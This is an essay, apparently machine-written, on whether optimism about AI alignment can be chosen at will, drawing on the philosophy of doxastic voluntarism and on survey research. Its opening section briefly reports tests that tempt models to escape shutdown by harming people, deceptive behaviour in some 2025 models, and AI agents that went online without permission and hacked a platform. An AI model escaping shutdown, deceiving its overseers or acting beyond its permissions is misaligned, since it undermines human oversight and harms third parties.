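# Whether optimism about AI alignment can be chosen at will

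## What optimism about alignment means, and what choosing it would involve

Optimism about AI alignment is the expectation that researchers will find out how to make AI systems do what people intend before such systems can cause a catastrophe. Computer scientists disagree about whether this expectation is correct. Some people also recommend optimism because they think hopeful people live or work better, which raises the separate question of whether anyone can come to expect something because it would be good to expect it. Aristotle wrote that we are not free in forming opinions, while the Stoic Epictetus, some four centuries later, counted opinion among the things that are up to us. Philosophers now use "doxastic voluntarism" for the view that at least some beliefs are under voluntary control, and "involuntarism" for its denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism*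 (2024) traces the dispute from these ancient beginnings through medieval arguments about religious faith to the present.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, gave advice of this kind at Davos on 22 January 2026. At the end of a conversation with Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, he encouraged everyone to be optimistic about the future. He added that, for quality of life, it is better "to err on the side of being an optimist and wrong" than to be a pessimist and right. *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (Akram, 2026) presents this as his parting message. The World Economic Forum's transcript shows that they had discussed robots, solar power, rockets and ageing, so he meant the future in general and not alignment. He had also told Fink that "we need to be very careful" with AI.

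Musk recommends optimism for its effect on optimists' lives, while allowing that they may be wrong. Philosophers call this a practical reason for a belief, as opposed to an epistemic reason, which bears on whether the belief is true.

People who worry about AI hear practical reasons too, and sometimes give them to themselves. Karl von Wendt, a novelist who has also founded four companies, listed several in an online post of December 2023: optimism feels better, optimists are more fun to be around, and hope supplies the energy to try things. His own hopes of persuading Germany to take the risks of AI seriously had sunk over two years. He found it harder and harder to get up and try, and thought a bit of optimism might help. (He opposed optimism about controlling AI all the same, because there the possible loss has no limit.)

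### What there is to be optimistic about

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. Today's language models first learn from vast amounts of human text and pick up a good deal about human values from it. Developers then train them further towards the behaviour they want. To test the result, researchers at the AI company Anthropic have one AI agent put the model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can escape only if people come to harm, while another model grades its behaviour. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes this method in *Alignment is not solved* and reports large improvements within six months of 2025. But he calls this work alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once people can't,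 many current methods will no longer work in the same way, and he calls what to do then "an unsolved problem".

Informed people read this record differently, and some see reasons for both optimism and worry. Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Leike's writing as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had gone onto the internet without permission and, in OpenAI's case, that swarms of them had hacked the software platform Hugging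 Face. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about alignment, told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans and "we don't know how to do that safely".

People can find grounds for either hope or alarm in the evidence about AI alignment. This matters to whether optimism can be chosen, because some voluntarists hold that people can believe at will precisely when the evidence is ambiguous.

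### Four things people call optimism

Von Wendt wrote his post in reply to Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, AI researchers who had started the website "AI Optimists" and published the essay "AI is easy to control" there. He defined optimism as a tendency to give good outcomes more weight than their expected value and bad outcomes less. Optimism in that sense is a bias, and he concluded that a perfectly rational reasoner could be neither an optimist nor a pessimist.

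Belrose answered that this was "not at all how I or Quintin are using the term". They meant the factual belief that alignment is easy, together with a few ethical and political values. Von Wendt granted that the word has other uses, but held that under great uncertainty, the way people weigh benefits and risks affects the probabilities they arrive at. He said that when he wants to found a company, he convinces himself that it will work. He added that if Belrose and Quintin thought their view was balanced, "optimism" might not be the best word for it, and that he would have expected more caveats. Another participant objected that a balanced look at the evidence can lead to a strong conclusion.

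Belrose is right that the word "optimism" need not imply bias. A doctor can be optimistic about a patient without being biased, and people in AI safety call themselves pessimists without meaning that their judgment is distorted. But von Wendt's remark about founding companies is a claim about psychology, so it can't be refuted by pointing to how the word is used. A confident forecast may rest on the evidence or on the forecaster's character, and it is hard to tell which from the written forecast alone.

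"Optimism about alignment" can mean several things, but here it will mean, unless otherwise noted, a high credence that researchers will solve alignment before AI systems can cause a catastrophe. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Published numbers seldom measure exactly this. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a critical response to their essay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports. Subtracting either figure from 100% doesn't give a credence that researchers will solve alignment, because humanity might survive with the problem unsolved if governments stopped the most dangerous projects in time or if the systems turned out less powerful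 than people feared. Enthusiasm about what AI will do for medicine or the economy, which Texas Public Radio describes in the faction known as effective accelerationists, isn't a credence about alignment either.

To believe outright that researchers will solve alignment is to take it as true, rather than to assign it a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who simply believes it will rain tomorrow while her credence is 0.85. People can also have high credence without outright belief. The holder of one ticket in a million-ticket lottery has a credence very close to 1 that it will lose, but may still not believe outright that it will. An outright belief about alignment can greatly change what someone does. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, seems to have stopped treating the question as open. He told Transformer that he had left his job because there was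 "no point" in more speculative alignment work, since he thinks current strategies will be enough.

Von Wendt's bias is a temperament, a lasting disposition that shows across many subjects. It can change what people do without changing the probabilities they assign. Suppose a project costs 30 and has a 0.2 chance of bringing in 100. Its expected return is 20, so on average it loses 10. A person who counts good outcomes at double their expected value puts the return at 40 and goes ahead for a gain of 10, even though she still correctly believes the chance of success is 0.2.

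Finally, optimism may be only a working assumption. In philosophers' usage, to accept a claim is to use it as a premise in planning or action, whether or not one believes it. Leike's strategy is to build an AI system that is as good as his own team at alignment research and trustworthy enough to be given the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. He argues that if people can work out how to do this, such a system can too. A team could organise three years of work around that premise while its members privately gave it a 30% chance of being true. Acceptance is a kind of action, or close to one, and people can act on assumptions they doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore places acceptance outside the dispute over voluntary belief. Acceptance may not satisfy someone who wants to be optimistic, however.

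### A researcher who wants a different number

Suppose a researcher tests AI models for a living. She has read the audit results and incident reports, and her credence that alignment will succeed in time is 0.2, which she thinks is about what the evidence supports. She also notices that she works badly at 0.2, putting off difficult experiments and losing afternoons to dread. She is convinced that she would work better at 0.6, so she wants that to be her credence.

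She does not want 0.95, because someone who thinks the problem is nearly solved has less reason to keep working on it, as Garriga-Alonso's departure shows. The practical case for optimism, at least for people who work on alignment, supports only a moderate amount.

To raise her credence from 0.2 to 0.6, she would have to move from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 3 to 2, a sixfold increase. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A single finding six times as probable if alignment succeeds as if it fails would therefore raise her credence to 0.6 with no effort of will. She has no such finding. Her wish to work better is about as probable whether alignment succeeds or fails, so it gives her almost no evidence either way.

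Real people have moved further than this. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. That cut the odds by a factor of between eight and nineteen. Transformer connects his new optimism with his view that current models are more aligned than he had anticipated. Leike says that early in 2025 the deceptive behaviour of several new models made him nervous enough to write an internal memo, and that later test results changed his mind. Both men may have misread the evidence, but by these accounts they changed their views because of it. The invented researcher wants a shift of comparable size because of the effect it would have on her afternoons.

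### Four grades of control

Whether a person can choose to be optimistic about alignment depends on what "can" means. In a 1988 paper, the American philosopher William Alston distinguished four ways something may be up to a person, and later writers still use his distinctions.

Direct control is the ability to bring something about just by deciding to. Most people can raise an arm or picture a pine tree this way. If the researcher had direct control over her credence, she could raise it from 0.2 to 0.6 just by deciding to, despite last week's bad test results and without any new evidence. She can picture success at will, but doing so doesn't change her credence.

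A person can do other things at once, such as open a door or switch on a light, but only by means of some further action and with some cooperation from the world. (Alston called this direct control too, but many later writers call it indirect. Here, "direct" covers only what a person can do just by deciding.) People can acquire some beliefs this way. Anyone holding a book can form a belief about the first word on page 3 by turning to the page. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* gives the example of a person in a dark room with a working light switch, who can come to believe that the light is on by flipping the switch.

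The reader of the book decides whether to form a belief about the word, but the printed text determines what that belief will be. The person at the switch can also choose what to believe, because she can change the fact her belief is about. The researcher is mostly in the reader's position, since she has no switch that would make an AI aligned. She can choose to open the file with tonight's audit scores and form an opinion about them, but the scores will determine what that opinion is.

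Long-range control is the ability to bring something about through a deliberate project, interrupted by other activities, as people do when they learn an instrument or train for a marathon. Applied to belief, it means managing what one reads, what one dwells on and whom one sees. The researcher might spend a year trying to reach 0.6 by taking the hopeful papers home and leaving the gloomy ones in the office, moving to a team whose members expect success, and giving up the forum where she used to read about catastrophe. Selim Berker notes in the Harvard seminar handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011) that Alston's list of such measures ends with hypnotism for hard cases.

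Berker also finds that Alston's scheme combines two separate questions, how long a result takes and whether a person's actions cause the result or constitute it. Writing a dissertation takes years, but the writing still constitutes the achievement. The researcher's year of selective reading would not itself be a way of being confident, and would at best cause confidence, as diet and exercise cause weight loss. Causes of this sort can fail.

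Alston ranked mere influence below control. A person has mere influence when her actions affect what she believes, although she was not aiming at any particular belief. Suppose the researcher changes laboratories for the salary, eats lunch with cheerful people for a year, and finds that her number has risen to 0.35. Alston seems also to have counted deliberate attempts that rarely succeed as mere influence. The standard example is a man who is persuaded by Pascal's wager that belief in God is the better bet, and who goes to mass and takes holy water in the hope that faith will follow. As Berker reads him, Alston thinks that a person has control over something only if she usually succeeds when she tries. Whether the year of hopeful reading counts as long-range control or mere influence therefore depends on how often such attempts succeed, which is a question for psychologists.

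Philosophers dispute some of the four more than others. Nearly everyone accepts that people influence their beliefs by what they read and whom they meet. Most contemporary authors deny direct control, and Alston argued that people have too little control of any kind for talk of duties to believe to make sense. Most of this literature is about outright belief, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the question of control over credences underexplored. The researcher's wish is about a credence. An argument that nobody can simply decide to believe a claim would have to be extended to show that she cannot raise her credence from 0.2 to 0.25. The encyclopedia also mentions that people may have more control over giving up a belief than over forming one. This would help a colleague who believed outright that alignment will fail, since he might manage to suspend judgement, neither believing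 nor disbelieving it. It is less clear how it would help someone who already treats the question as open and assigns it a probability.

She might also settle for less than she asked for. If a working assumption or a sunnier temperament got her through the difficult experiments, she might stop caring about reaching 0.6. Whether that would be good for her depends on why the low credence was hurting her work, which she may not know. Her job adds a further difficulty, because she has to judge whether AI systems are safe, and the credence she wants to change is part of how she makes that judgment. Any view of voluntary belief therefore has to address two questions about her. What can she do about the 0.2 without new evidence? If she does it, how far can she and her colleagues still trust her reading of the next set of results?

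## The view that nobody can simply decide to be optimistic

Involuntarists think that the researcher can't change her 0.2 just by deciding to. Some make the psychological claim that human minds happen to lack the power to believe at will, much as human stomachs can't digest on command. They base this on what people find when they try. Others make a conceptual claim, based on what a belief is. They say that nothing could count as a belief if its owner had simply decided to have it, so no mind of any kind could have the power. If this is correct, no amount of practice would help her.

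### Half a billion dollars for a belief

In his 1988 paper distinguishing the grades of control, Alston asked readers to start believing immediately that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. To give them a reason to try, he told them to imagine being offered $500 million for success and caring much more about the money than about the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reported that he had no power to believe at will and very much doubted that any human being did.

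Alston hesitated to call this an argument. It is an experiment that each reader performs on herself, followed by a generalisation. The money matters because without it, one could suspect that people fail to believe absurd things only because they don't want to. The reward makes them want to, so if they still don't believe, they must lack the ability.

Immanuel Kant had earlier made a similar observation about pleasant beliefs, which are closer to the researcher's case. He said that if the will acted directly on conviction, people would constantly form "chimeras of a happy condition" and hold them to be true. People who lie awake before a biopsy result would be better off spending the night expecting good news, and they would do so if they could choose to.

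One weakness of Alston's example is that it uses an obviously false claim, whereas alignment is an open question on which informed people disagree. A person who can't believe that Britain rules Ohio may still be able to make up her mind about something uncertain.

Other involuntarists chose better examples. Richard Feldman, who taught in Rochester, New York, wrote that it snows there about half the time in winter and that he was unsure whether it was snowing as he wrote. He could not make himself believe either that it was or that it wasn't just by thinking about it. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century English Dominican, held that nobody can command himself to assent to one side of an open question, and so he has to suspend judgement. Descartes came to the opposite view by introspection. He thought the power to give or withhold assent was so obvious that he counted it among the first notions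 innate in us. Introspection has not produced agreement, which is a reason to be cautious about any argument that relies on it.

Alston argued that people who think they have chosen a belief on an open question either had no real alternative and only felt as if they were choosing, or chose a premise to act on, which is acceptance and not belief. Some voluntarists reject this argument when the evidence is truly ambiguous, and others reject it for beliefs that help make themselves true. The researcher's case is harder than either description suggests. Whether alignment will be solved is an open question to her, but what her evidence supports is mostly or entirely settled. In trying to move to 0.6, she is therefore trying to adopt an estimate she already thinks is wrong, which is more like Alston's colony example than Feldman's snow example.

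Munroe (2025), in *Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?*, explains why offering people money doesn't enable them to believe something at will. The explanation depends on how minds work and assumes little about the nature of belief. Nobody could earn a million dollars by believing for a moment that she is ten feet tall, but anyone could earn it by imagining that she is. Similarly, people can imagine playing billiards with David Hume in 1733, but they can't make the scene seem like a memory. They can also picture the words on a page wiggling, but they can't make the words look as if they are really moving.

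Munroe points out that believing and imagining draw on the same concepts and much of the same brain activity, and that nothing in a thought itself shows which it is. The mind therefore has to infer where each thought came from. It uses the thoughts it classes as beliefs to guide action and further reasoning, and keeps the ones it classes as imaginary separate. If Munroe is right, the researcher can't simply decide to treat a picture of success as a forecast. Munroe acknowledges that this sorting process makes mistakes and that wishes and social loyalties affect what people believe, but nobody can cause such a mistake just by deciding to.

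Sharon Ryan objected to Alston's test in 2003, arguing that being unable to do something for money doesn't show that a person lacks freedom in the matter. In her example, she is driving down a road and sees a mother walking with her child. She asks herself whether to run them over, immediately decides not to, and drives on. She couldn't bring herself to run them over for a million dollars, yet she drives on freely.

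Ryan is right about the driver, but her case differs from the researcher's. The driver doesn't hit anyone because she doesn't want to, and the money doesn't change that. The researcher does want to hold a credence of 0.6, but when she tries, her credence doesn't change. If a driver tried wholeheartedly to turn and the car went straight on, we would suspect a problem with the steering rather than doubt that she wanted to turn.

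Ryan might answer that this is the wrong sort of freedom to require. She and some other philosophers hold that a belief is free when it responds properly to reasons, even if the believer could not have believed otherwise. Matthias Steup, a leading member of this group, thinks it mere "chauvinism" to call actions free because they respond to practical reasons while denying that beliefs are free when they respond to evidence. If Steup and Ryan are right, the researcher holds her 0.2 freely, since she would revise it if the test results changed, and others may fairly hold her responsible for it. But she still can't change it to 0.6, because this kind of freedom means following the evidence, and her evidence hasn't changed.

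### A belief one knows one has chosen

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that believing at will was impossible for any creature, whatever its psychology. His essay "Deciding to Believe", which dates from 1970, is still the usual starting point. Following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can set out its main argument like this:

1. Anyone who could believe things at will could come to believe a claim whether or not she thought it true.
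2. She would know that she had this power.
3. To believe a claim is to take it to be true.
4. So she could not regard something as a belief of hers while knowing that she had taken it up regardless of its truth.
5. So she could never know, of any particular belief, that she had acquired it at will.
6. But someone who could never recognise a single use of the power would not know that she had it, which contradicts step 2.

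Suppose the researcher decides on Monday night to believe outright that alignment will be solved, because she would sleep better, and suppose she succeeds. On Tuesday a colleague asks why she believes it. She remembers Monday night, and the only reason she can give is that the belief helps her sleep. Once she notices this, she can no longer regard her state of mind as a view about alignment.

Barbara Winters replied in 1979 that step 2 is false, or at least unsupported. People can have abilities without knowing it, as someone can have perfect pitch for years before a piano teacher notices. In the same way, a person might be able to believe things at will and never realise it.

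Another reply distinguishes how a person acquires a belief from what sustains it. The researcher might decide on Monday to believe, and find on Tuesday that audit scores she had considered weak evidence now seem conclusive. She then holds the belief because of the scores, and can regard it as a belief even while remembering her decision. She will think that before Monday she had failed to see what the scores meant. This reply works only if the decision alone changes how the scores look to her, and Feldman's failure with the snow suggests that it usually doesn't.

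Jonathan Bennett replied in 1990 with a story about a community called Credam. Its members, the Credamites, occasionally notice that a belief they lack would be good to have, and some give in to the temptation to will themselves to have it. They do this only with claims for which they already see some evidence, where they "could sanely have inclined the other way". A Credamite wills himself to find the other side more probable, succeeds, and then forgets having done so. The Internet Encyclopedia adds the case of a sick Credamite who thinks her recovery possible but unlikely, and knows that believing in it would improve her chances. She chooses to believe that she will recover, then forgets that she chose to.

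The Credamites know in general that they can believe at will, since nothing stops them from knowing what kind of creature they are, but they never notice themselves doing it. So Williams was wrong to think that someone must be able to identify a particular use of a power to know that she has it.

One of Bennett's imagined Credamites, who can choose a belief and then forget having chosen it, could become optimistic at will, as the researcher wants. If she tested AI models for a living, she could put the probability that alignment succeeds at 0.2 on Monday and 0.6 on Tuesday, and think the week's results had persuaded her. Nothing in the concept of belief rules this out, but she would have to forget her decision. If she read about it in Monday's diary entry, she would be back in the position Williams described, knowing that she had chosen the belief. Human beings do not forget their decisions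 so conveniently, and Bennett never claimed that they were Credamites. He thought human belief was involuntary, but was dissatisfied with every explanation of this that he could find.

Most philosophers now think that Williams's argument fails as it stands. Winters herself defended a more modest thesis, which the example of the Credamites doesn't refute. She held that nobody can believe both that she has a certain belief and that it arose and persists in a way unrelated to its truth. This is still a serious obstacle for someone with an ordinary memory. Once the researcher has adopted her optimism for the sake of her work, she must either forget why she adopted it or find some other ground for it.

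Dion Scott-Kakures located the obstacle earlier, in the act itself. When a driver turns left, her intention guides her throughout the turn as she adjusts the wheel. The researcher can't guide herself to 0.6 in this way, because she would check her progress by the same standards on which her evidence supports 0.2. To reach 0.6, she would have to stop monitoring herself at some point, and he argued that an act nobody monitors is not something a person does directly.

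Dana Radcliffe answered that a person's outlook need not conflict with the belief they want to adopt. Someone who grew up in isolation and has never heard the arguments for or against God's existence might want to believe in God and find nothing in their current views that rules it out. This answer may apply to a newcomer who has just heard of alignment, but it doesn't apply to a researcher who has spent years acquiring reasons for the estimate they would like to give up.

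### What "I would work better" is an answer to

The American philosopher Pamela Hieronymi reached Williams's conclusion by an argument that doesn't depend on what people know or remember about their beliefs. In *Controlling Attitudes* (2004), she argued that people cannot believe in the way they ordinarily act. She began with ordinary voluntary actions, such as raising an arm. People can do this for any reason that seems to them to make it worthwhile, such as that a taxi is coming or that someone has bet they won't. When they act, they settle the question of whether to do it, and every benefit of doing it bears on that question.

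Someone who believes that alignment will be solved is committed to answering "yes" to the question of whether it will be. Some reasons bear on that question, such as a run of good test results. Other reasons bear only on whether the belief would be good to have. To believe at will, a researcher would have to answer the question about alignment for a reason that she herself sees as irrelevant to it, and citing such a reason would not answer the question.

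A researcher who is asked whether alignment will be solved in time might reply, "I would work better if I thought so." This may well be true, and it is relevant to several decisions, including whether to take a holiday or see a doctor. But it is not evidence that alignment will be solved in time, just as being late is not evidence that a bridge is safe.

If this view is right, someone who can't decide to be optimistic isn't weak-willed. Hieronymi compares such a person to a draughtsman who can't draw a square circle, and who is no less skilled than anyone else. A bigger reward or a more desperate need wouldn't help, because it would make optimism more beneficial without providing evidence that alignment will succeed.

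Kieran Setiya objected in 2008 that the argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, he said, nobody could voluntarily intend to form a belief, since an intention also settles a question. Hieronymi replied the following year that this conclusion was correct. She had already written that "you can no more intend at will than believe at will", and an example makes the claim less strange than it sounds. A friend offers to pay the researcher $50 at midnight if she then intends to work on Sunday, whether or not she goes on to work. She sees no point in working on Sunday. The $50 gives her a reason to have the intention but no reason to work, and she will find it hard to intend something she sees no reason to do. Setiya's objection is therefore weaker than he supposed.

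The more damaging criticism is that her argument may be sound and still not matter much. Vermaire (2022), in *In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism*, uses a case from Susanna Rinard in which a team of miners is trapped underground, and a rich eccentric will rescue them only if one of them comes to believe that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. One miner explains that he can't form the belief without giving up his present standards of evidence. Vermaire says his companions would be furious and would wonder why he wanted to keep those standards.

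People sometimes acquire beliefs on purpose, as when they switch on a light in order to believe that it is on. Vermaire imagines a pill that changes a person's standards of evidence, so that she takes her football team's losing record as a sign that it will win the championship. Involuntarists usually reply that such people only cause themselves to have a belief and do not form it intentionally. Vermaire doubts that there is a difference. Someone who arranges weekly rehearsals in a garage, for example, both causes himself to be in a band and forms a band.

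Vermaire also sees a trick of timing in the claim that nobody can settle a question by reasons she doesn't take to settle it. A person can't settle a question by reasons she currently finds inadequate, but those reasons may convince her tomorrow. Similarly, a person who knows no Spanish can't read *Don Quixote* in the original this afternoon, but she may be able to in a few years.

Vermaire is right that the researcher wants to wake up at 0.6 and does not care how philosophers classify the way she got there. But the pill doesn't exist, and Vermaire's nearest real example is Pascal's churchgoing, which is slow and may not work. Nobody in this dispute has described how to get from 0.2 to 0.6 just by deciding to, so anyone who advises her to be optimistic should also give her a method.

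### From outright belief to credence

Unlike an outright belief, a credence of 0.6 that alignment will succeed is neither true nor false. Failure wouldn't refute it, just as a dry afternoon doesn't refute a forecast of a 60% chance of rain. Williams's premise that to believe something is to take it to be true therefore doesn't apply to credences as it stands.

The premise is easy to repair. A credence is supposed to reflect how likely something is, given what one knows, so the researcher can't treat 0.6 as her estimate while knowing that she picked it to improve her afternoons. Bennett's story needs no repair, because Credamites will themselves to find one side more probable.

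Hieronymi's argument applies even more easily to degrees of belief. Someone who thinks there is a 0.2 probability that alignment will be solved hasn't settled whether it will be, but she has answered the question of how likely it is. "I would work better if I were more optimistic" doesn't answer either question.

Setiya criticized Hieronymi but also had his own argument against believing at will, which was about confidence from the start. As Vermaire reconstructs it, a person who forms a belief as an intentional action knows that she is doing so without regard for its truth. To form a belief is to become more confident of something, and becoming more confident without regard for the truth is irrational. Nobody can have a level of confidence that she herself believes to be irrational, so only a confused person could form a belief at will.

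Vermaire objects that someone can be in the process of becoming more confident without yet being more confident, just as a much-decorated soldier at a medal ceremony is becoming even more decorated before anyone has pinned on the new medal. The point is fair, but it only postpones the researcher's difficulty. She must eventually reach a confidence of 0.6, and if she still thinks then that the evidence supports 0.2, she will consider her own confidence irrational. She can avoid this only if her view of the evidence has also changed by then.

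Setiya's last premise does not rule out small changes in confidence. The researcher thinks her evidence supports *about* 0.2, and neither 0.18 nor 0.23 would strike her as irrational. Alston's test is also less informative about small changes. If she is offered $500 million to go from 0.2 to 0.25, she can say "0.25", write it in a survey, or bet as if it were her credence, because those are actions under her direct control. But she may be unable to tell whether her confidence has moved too, since few people know their own credences to within 0.05. The change she actually wants is a sixfold increase in the odds, and she would notice if she had come to think success more likely than failure. For a change that large, the case against deciding is about as strong for credence as for belief.

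### What people outside philosophy think

Involuntarists argue that anyone who tries to choose a belief will find they can't, and that the concept of belief, which everyone supposedly shares, rules it out. Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2018), in *Choosing and Refusing*, therefore tested whether ordinary people share that concept. They reasoned that people could hardly be so good at working out what others believe if they misunderstood what belief is. If a chosen belief were a contradiction, ordinary people would reject stories about one. About 1,500 Americans, recruited online, took part in seven experiments.

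One of their stories closely resembles the researcher's situation. Mrs Platters hears an expert on the radio say that people are more satisfied with their lives when they believe that humans will discover intelligent extraterrestrials within their lifetime. She wants to be more satisfied, so she chooses to believe it. Other participants read versions about nine other mental states, in which she chose, for example, to know it, want it or intend it. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the 35 people who read about belief rated the statement that she can choose to believe it 6.0 on average, the highest score for any of the ten states.

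Participants gave only 4.97 to the statement that she now believes it because she made that choice. In an earlier version, in which a governor requires his staff to believe that a bill will pass, the average for this statement did not differ significantly from the neutral 4, although the average for "can choose" was 5.58. Participants agreed more strongly that she could choose than that her choice had worked, and an involuntarist would say that only the second answer matters.

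In another experiment, 213 participants read about Malcolm, who has planned a party and reads that the chance of rain tomorrow is 5%, 50% or 95%. In some versions he is an optimist and refuses to believe that it will rain, and in others he is a pessimist and chooses to believe that it will. Participants then rated whether Malcolm believes it will rain. His declaration affected their ratings far more than the forecast did. The average was 2.54 when he refused to believe it despite a 95% chance of rain, and 5.63 when he chose to believe it despite a 5% chance.

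The three philosophers took this as strong evidence that people regard belief as voluntary, but there is a simpler reading. In ordinary English, "I refuse to believe it's going to rain" means that one doesn't believe it. Participants who took Malcolm at his word would have given the same answers without supposing that a decision had produced his state of mind. They also didn't always take him at his word. When he saw what looked like drops hitting the window sill and refused to believe that it was raining, they were undecided about whether he believed it (3.94). When he had only read a weather report, they thought that he didn't (2.48).

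The evidence that willpower matters was weaker than the researchers suggested. In a version where only 30% of legislators supported the governor's bill, participants were more inclined to say that Mrs Platters could choose to believe it would pass if she was strong-willed (5.51) than if she was weak-willed (4.77), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. With 70% support, the difference was smaller and further from significance.

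The last two experiments addressed likely objections from involuntarists. In the story, a man called Eric hears a stirring speech and chooses, "right now", to believe that "we can do the impossible". Participants agreed that he immediately believes it (5.74), but tended to deny that someone who resolves to do something impossible actually does it (3.11). When participants could also tick "accepts" and "imagines", 57 out of 60 still ticked "believes". But the story also says that the speech deeply impressed Eric, so the speaker may have persuaded him, in which case he had no need to decide.

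In *Are We Pre-Theoretically Committed to Doxastic Voluntarism?*, Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt (2023) disputed the whole approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people in their experiments called a belief chosen even when the believer had acquired it by clearly indirect means. As they had predicted, people were especially willing to speak of choosing when they also held someone responsible, and not only for beliefs. Similarly, we say that a man chose to miss his train when he only chose to have another drink. If "she chose to believe it" can describe this kind of indirect choice, then Mrs Platters's high scores are no evidence of direct control. The word "immediately" in Eric's story doesn't show direct control either, because it describes speed, and someone who flips a light switch also gains a new belief within a second, though by indirect means.

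Nottelmann and his colleagues go further and doubt that surveys can settle the matter when respondents have never distinguished direct from indirect control. If they are right, surveys can't show that the involuntarists are right either.

"Belief" may also have more than one meaning in everyday speech. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, by Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, reports three studies with 1,843 American adults, who attributed one kind of belief when its main role was to track the truth and another when it had a different role, such as signalling loyalty. The governor's staff were under pressure to show loyalty, so some participants may have had the second kind in mind. The researcher wants the first kind, because a belief that only showed loyalty to her team would not make her expect the experiments to succeed.

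People's accounts of themselves are closer to what Alston reported. *People judge others to have more voluntary control over beliefs* (Cusimano and Goodwin, 2020) reports seven studies in which participants thought other people were more able to change their beliefs voluntarily than they were themselves. This happened, for example, when the other person disagreed with them. Participants tended to explain their judgements of others with general ideas such as "Anyone can choose to believe anything", according to PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (2020). Corey Cusimano told PsyPost that the feeling of having little control is probably "closer to the truth", though he did not think that psychologists had fully established this.

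The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests why the feeling might deserve more weight. People know their own evidence and reasoning better than anyone else's. When I consider whether I could change my mind, I notice my reasons for my view, but I usually can't see your reasons for yours. If this is right, the scores for Mrs Platters may be high partly because participants were judging somebody else.

PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial* describes further research, involving Cusimano, in which participants recommended optimistic beliefs more strongly the more moral good they expected those beliefs to do. They thought a husband had a greater obligation to be optimistic than a friend with the same evidence. Cusimano cautioned that other scientists should try to replicate the result. But it fits the earlier finding, since telling people what they ought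 to believe is easier if one thinks they can believe it at will.

None of these participants judged anyone's views about AI, so applying the findings to disputes over alignment is an inference. But Cusimano and Goodwin suggest that the difference between how people see themselves and others could make real disagreements worse. An optimist who has read the test results may feel she has no choice about her view, yet suppose that the pessimist could stop being gloomy if he wanted to. The pessimist may feel just as constrained by the incident reports and think she has chosen the comfortable view. If the pattern holds among AI researchers, both would be inclined to accuse the other of choosing a view whether or not it was true, so the accusation would be poor evidence that either had done so.

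## The view that one can decide when the evidence leaves room

Many voluntarists hold that people can choose what to believe when they have evidence for a claim but not enough to settle it. They can still accept that nobody believes obvious falsehoods for money, or believes anything for a reason that has no bearing on its truth. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that the will can choose one side of a question when something attracts it to that side but leaves the understanding undecided. John Locke generally denied that people control their beliefs directly, but he made a narrow exception for ambiguous evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

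In 2001 the American philosopher Carl Ginet gave some everyday examples. A juror decides to believe that the defendant is guilty. A poker player decides to believe that her opponent is bluffing. Someone fifty miles into a road trip decides to believe that he locked the front door. All three have evidence that Ginet calls "noncompelling". In 2010 Philip Nickel similarly argued that people can believe a claim voluntarily if their evidence for it is "adequate but not conclusive".

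Alston suggests that such people only choose a premise to act on. This fits the poker player fairly well, since she has to call or fold whatever she believes. The driver is harder to explain this way. If he has only decided not to turn back, he may keep worrying all afternoon that the door is open, but if he has come to believe that he locked it, the worry should stop. Some people do seem to settle such questions and stop worrying. It is hard even for them to tell whether they decided to believe or just remembered that they always lock the door.

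Steup thinks that beliefs are free when they respond to evidence, so he doesn't need special cases where the evidence leaves room. He counts any verdict that a person reaches by weighing the evidence as a decision. His recurring example is someone who concludes from the evidence in a court case that the defendant is guilty or innocent. But a juror who is free in this sense can't return the other verdict just because she prefers it.

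### Deciding that Jones did it

The most developed argument for choice begins with the fact that evidence often improves gradually. As you walk towards a distant road sign, it is a blur at first, and you should suspend judgement about the words on it. From two feet away, you should believe that they are "Exit 15". Blake Roeber, a philosopher at Notre Dame, thinks that somewhere along the way your evidence supports believing and suspending judgement equally well, so either would be rational. Philosophers call a case permissive when the same evidence rationally allows more than one attitude to a claim.

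In *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, Roeber argues that people can believe at will in cases rather like this. His argument requires only that some people think they are in a permissive case, whether or not such cases exist. These people must also feel compelled neither to believe the claim nor to suspend judgement on it, and must find both options more attractive than disbelieving it. Roeber calls their situation an "equipollent case".

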